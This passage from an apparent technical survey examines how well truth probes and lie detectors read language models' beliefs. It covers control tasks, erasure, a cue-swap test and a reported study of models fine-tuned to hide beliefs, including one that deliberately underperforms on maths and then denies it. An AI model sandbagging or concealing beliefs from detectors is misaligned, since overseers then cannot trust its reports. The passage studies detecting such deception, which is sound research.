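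*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as unnatural. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity therefore partly reflects how different the real and control tasks are. It can help explain an attacker's success, but low selectivity doesn't prove that the activations lack the signal.

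### One probe for every condition

If a truth probe is refitted for each condition, differences in its scores can come from the probe as well as the model. Jayabahu tested 14 system prompts on the same Llama model. A single probe, fitted with another prompt and then kept fixed, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, and those scores alone might suggest that some prompts made the model hide the truth. For one prompt, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

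Both the original probe and a refitted one are useful for testing erasure. Applying the original probe to the edited activations measures how much it relied on what the edit removed. Refitting a probe on those activations measures how well a probe can predict truth from what remains. A gap between the two scores doesn't by itself mean that the edit removed information about truth.

### When a trace affects the truth probe

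If an attacker succeeds, some function of the activations reveals the token, but the truth probe may compute a different function. In the balanced example, an attacker can recover the token from the pair $(t,q)$, but a linear probe that uses only $t$ gives a true "Yes" and a true "No" the same score, so the leaked token information does not affect that probe's scores.

The same trace can affect a nonlinear truth probe if the token correlates with truth in the training data. Suppose an edited activation has two coordinates. The first, $y$, equals $t$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is chosen at random from 1 and −1 for "Yes" answers, and from 3 and −3 for "No" answers. Its average is zero for both tokens, and only its size depends on which token the model gave.

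If 80% of the "Yes" answers and 20% of the "No" answers in the training data are true, a linear probe gives the second coordinate no weight, because its sign is random. It has an AUROC of 0.921 on any mix of new data. A neural network can infer the token from the coordinate's size, and the best possible score is then

$$2y+(\ln 4)\,a .$$

This gives an AUROC of 0.956 on data like the training set, but only 0.762 if the correlation reverses. A linear probe with no erasure scored exactly the same in the earlier version of this example. If the training data had been balanced, the token would not have helped the network, which could have ignored it.

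Correlation can also affect a linear probe, as when LEACE turns $t$ into $t-0.6a$. Even with balanced training data, the token may affect activations differently in new settings. Suppose the training activations are $(2a,\,t)$, so LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. In longer conversations, the activations might become $(2a,\,t+0.5a)$. The fitted eraser still changes only the first coordinate, so a probe that reads the second coordinate now favours "Yes" answers. Testing the attacker on new data from the original setting would not reveal this.

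### The cue-swap test

The most direct test is to keep truth fixed, change the token, and measure how the probe's score changes. Let $m$ be the probe's average score in each of the four groups. The two effects to measure are

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}=m(\text{true "Yes"})-m(\text{true "No"}),\qquad \Delta_{\text{false}}=m(\text{false "Yes"})-m(\text{false "No"}).$$

Dividing each effect by the probe's average gap between true and false answers puts probes on a common scale. The table shows the test results for four probes from the examples, each with a gap of 2.

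| Probe's score | Effect on true answers | Effect on false answers | Effects as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 0 | 0% and 0% |
| $t+q/2$, balanced data | +1 | −1 | +50% and −50% |
| $t-0.6a$, after LEACE on 80/20 data | −1.2 | −1.2 | −60% and −60% |
| $t+0.5a$, after the change of setting | +1 | +1 | +50% and +50% |

The second and third probes read activations from which no linear attacker can predict the token overall, yet the token strongly affects their scores. Averaging the second probe's two effects would hide this problem, so they should be reported separately. With the last probe, a true "No" scores only 1 more than a false "Yes", half the usual gap. If the effect were greater than 100%, the false "Yes" would score higher.

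For ordinary yes/no questions, a researcher can't change only the token and keep the answer true. Truth equals $aq$, so changing "Yes" to "No" requires changing the correct answer too. A researcher can compare a true "Yes" to "Is Paris in France?" with a true "No" to "Is Paris in Spain?", averaged over many matched questions. But the difference may come from the question, and rewriting questions with "not" would add negation as another cue. Arbitrary answer symbols avoid this problem because the researcher can swap the meanings of "L" and "K", or reorder multiple-choice options, without changing the question or the meaning of the answer.

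The test also works for other cues. Klein used it in the biography experiment, changing only the person's gender. To study personas, Sturgeon and colleagues took falsehoods on the same topics and compared those that people in the character's era believed with those they didn't. The character should endorse only the first kind. One kind may sound more plausible than the other, so the comparison also needs scores from the model without a persona.

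A small effect shows that the current probe barely responds to that cue in the tested setting. A new probe trained on the same activations could still learn to use the remaining trace of the cue.

### A clean audit doesn't identify a belief

Passing all these tests would rule out some explanations for a probe's score, but the probe could still depend on a cue nobody has considered, or on something specific to the kinds of lies in its training data. *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, illustrates the second problem. It reported that lie detectors worked much worse on models trained to keep a secret than on models prompted to lie.

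In the prompted tests, system prompts led the models to lie about trivia they knew. For the other tests, the researchers trained 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. For example, one kind deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and another believed that the user was female. The models denied these things when asked. They reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers kept only the responses where this reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief.

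They also looked for the beliefs in tasks unlike the training examples. For instance, when asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, a model that believed the user was female chose feminine word forms. On average, the gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

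The table gives the median scores of the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

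Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set using ordinary chat data. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less for the two probes. But an AUROC of 0.75 is still far from reliable. The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a system prompt to produce the same secret about gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later decline. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompt, which suggests they didn't generalise to this kind of lie.

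The researchers didn't erase any cues, so the study doesn't measure how much erasure might have helped. The "Did you lie?" probe used the same follow-up question and possible replies in the prompted and trained versions, so erasing "Yes" and "No" is unlikely to reverse its decline on the trained models.

A fourth detector, a language model that judged whether the tested model was lying, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But it could read their written reasoning, and the researchers had selected responses where that reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so this kind of test can include only beliefs that are visible somewhere. In *Did you lie?*, they conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. They find it more plausible that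 detectors could be one of several tools for auditing a model.

Probe accuracy also doesn't establish whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, a linear probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting the directions that encoded this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties the paper tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

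*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a similar gap for truth. Ghosh prompted Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labelled 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true", as one would expect if the probes measured a belief that determined the answers.

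But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also tested a truth probe at the answer position. Its scores correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A probe can therefore predict a model's answers well even if the direction it reads contributes little to them.

It isn't clear what produced the rest of the effect. Ghosh thinks the persona influences the answer through some other feature, but is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect. Ghosh also tested only linear probes, so the removal could have left nonlinear traces of truth that later layers used.
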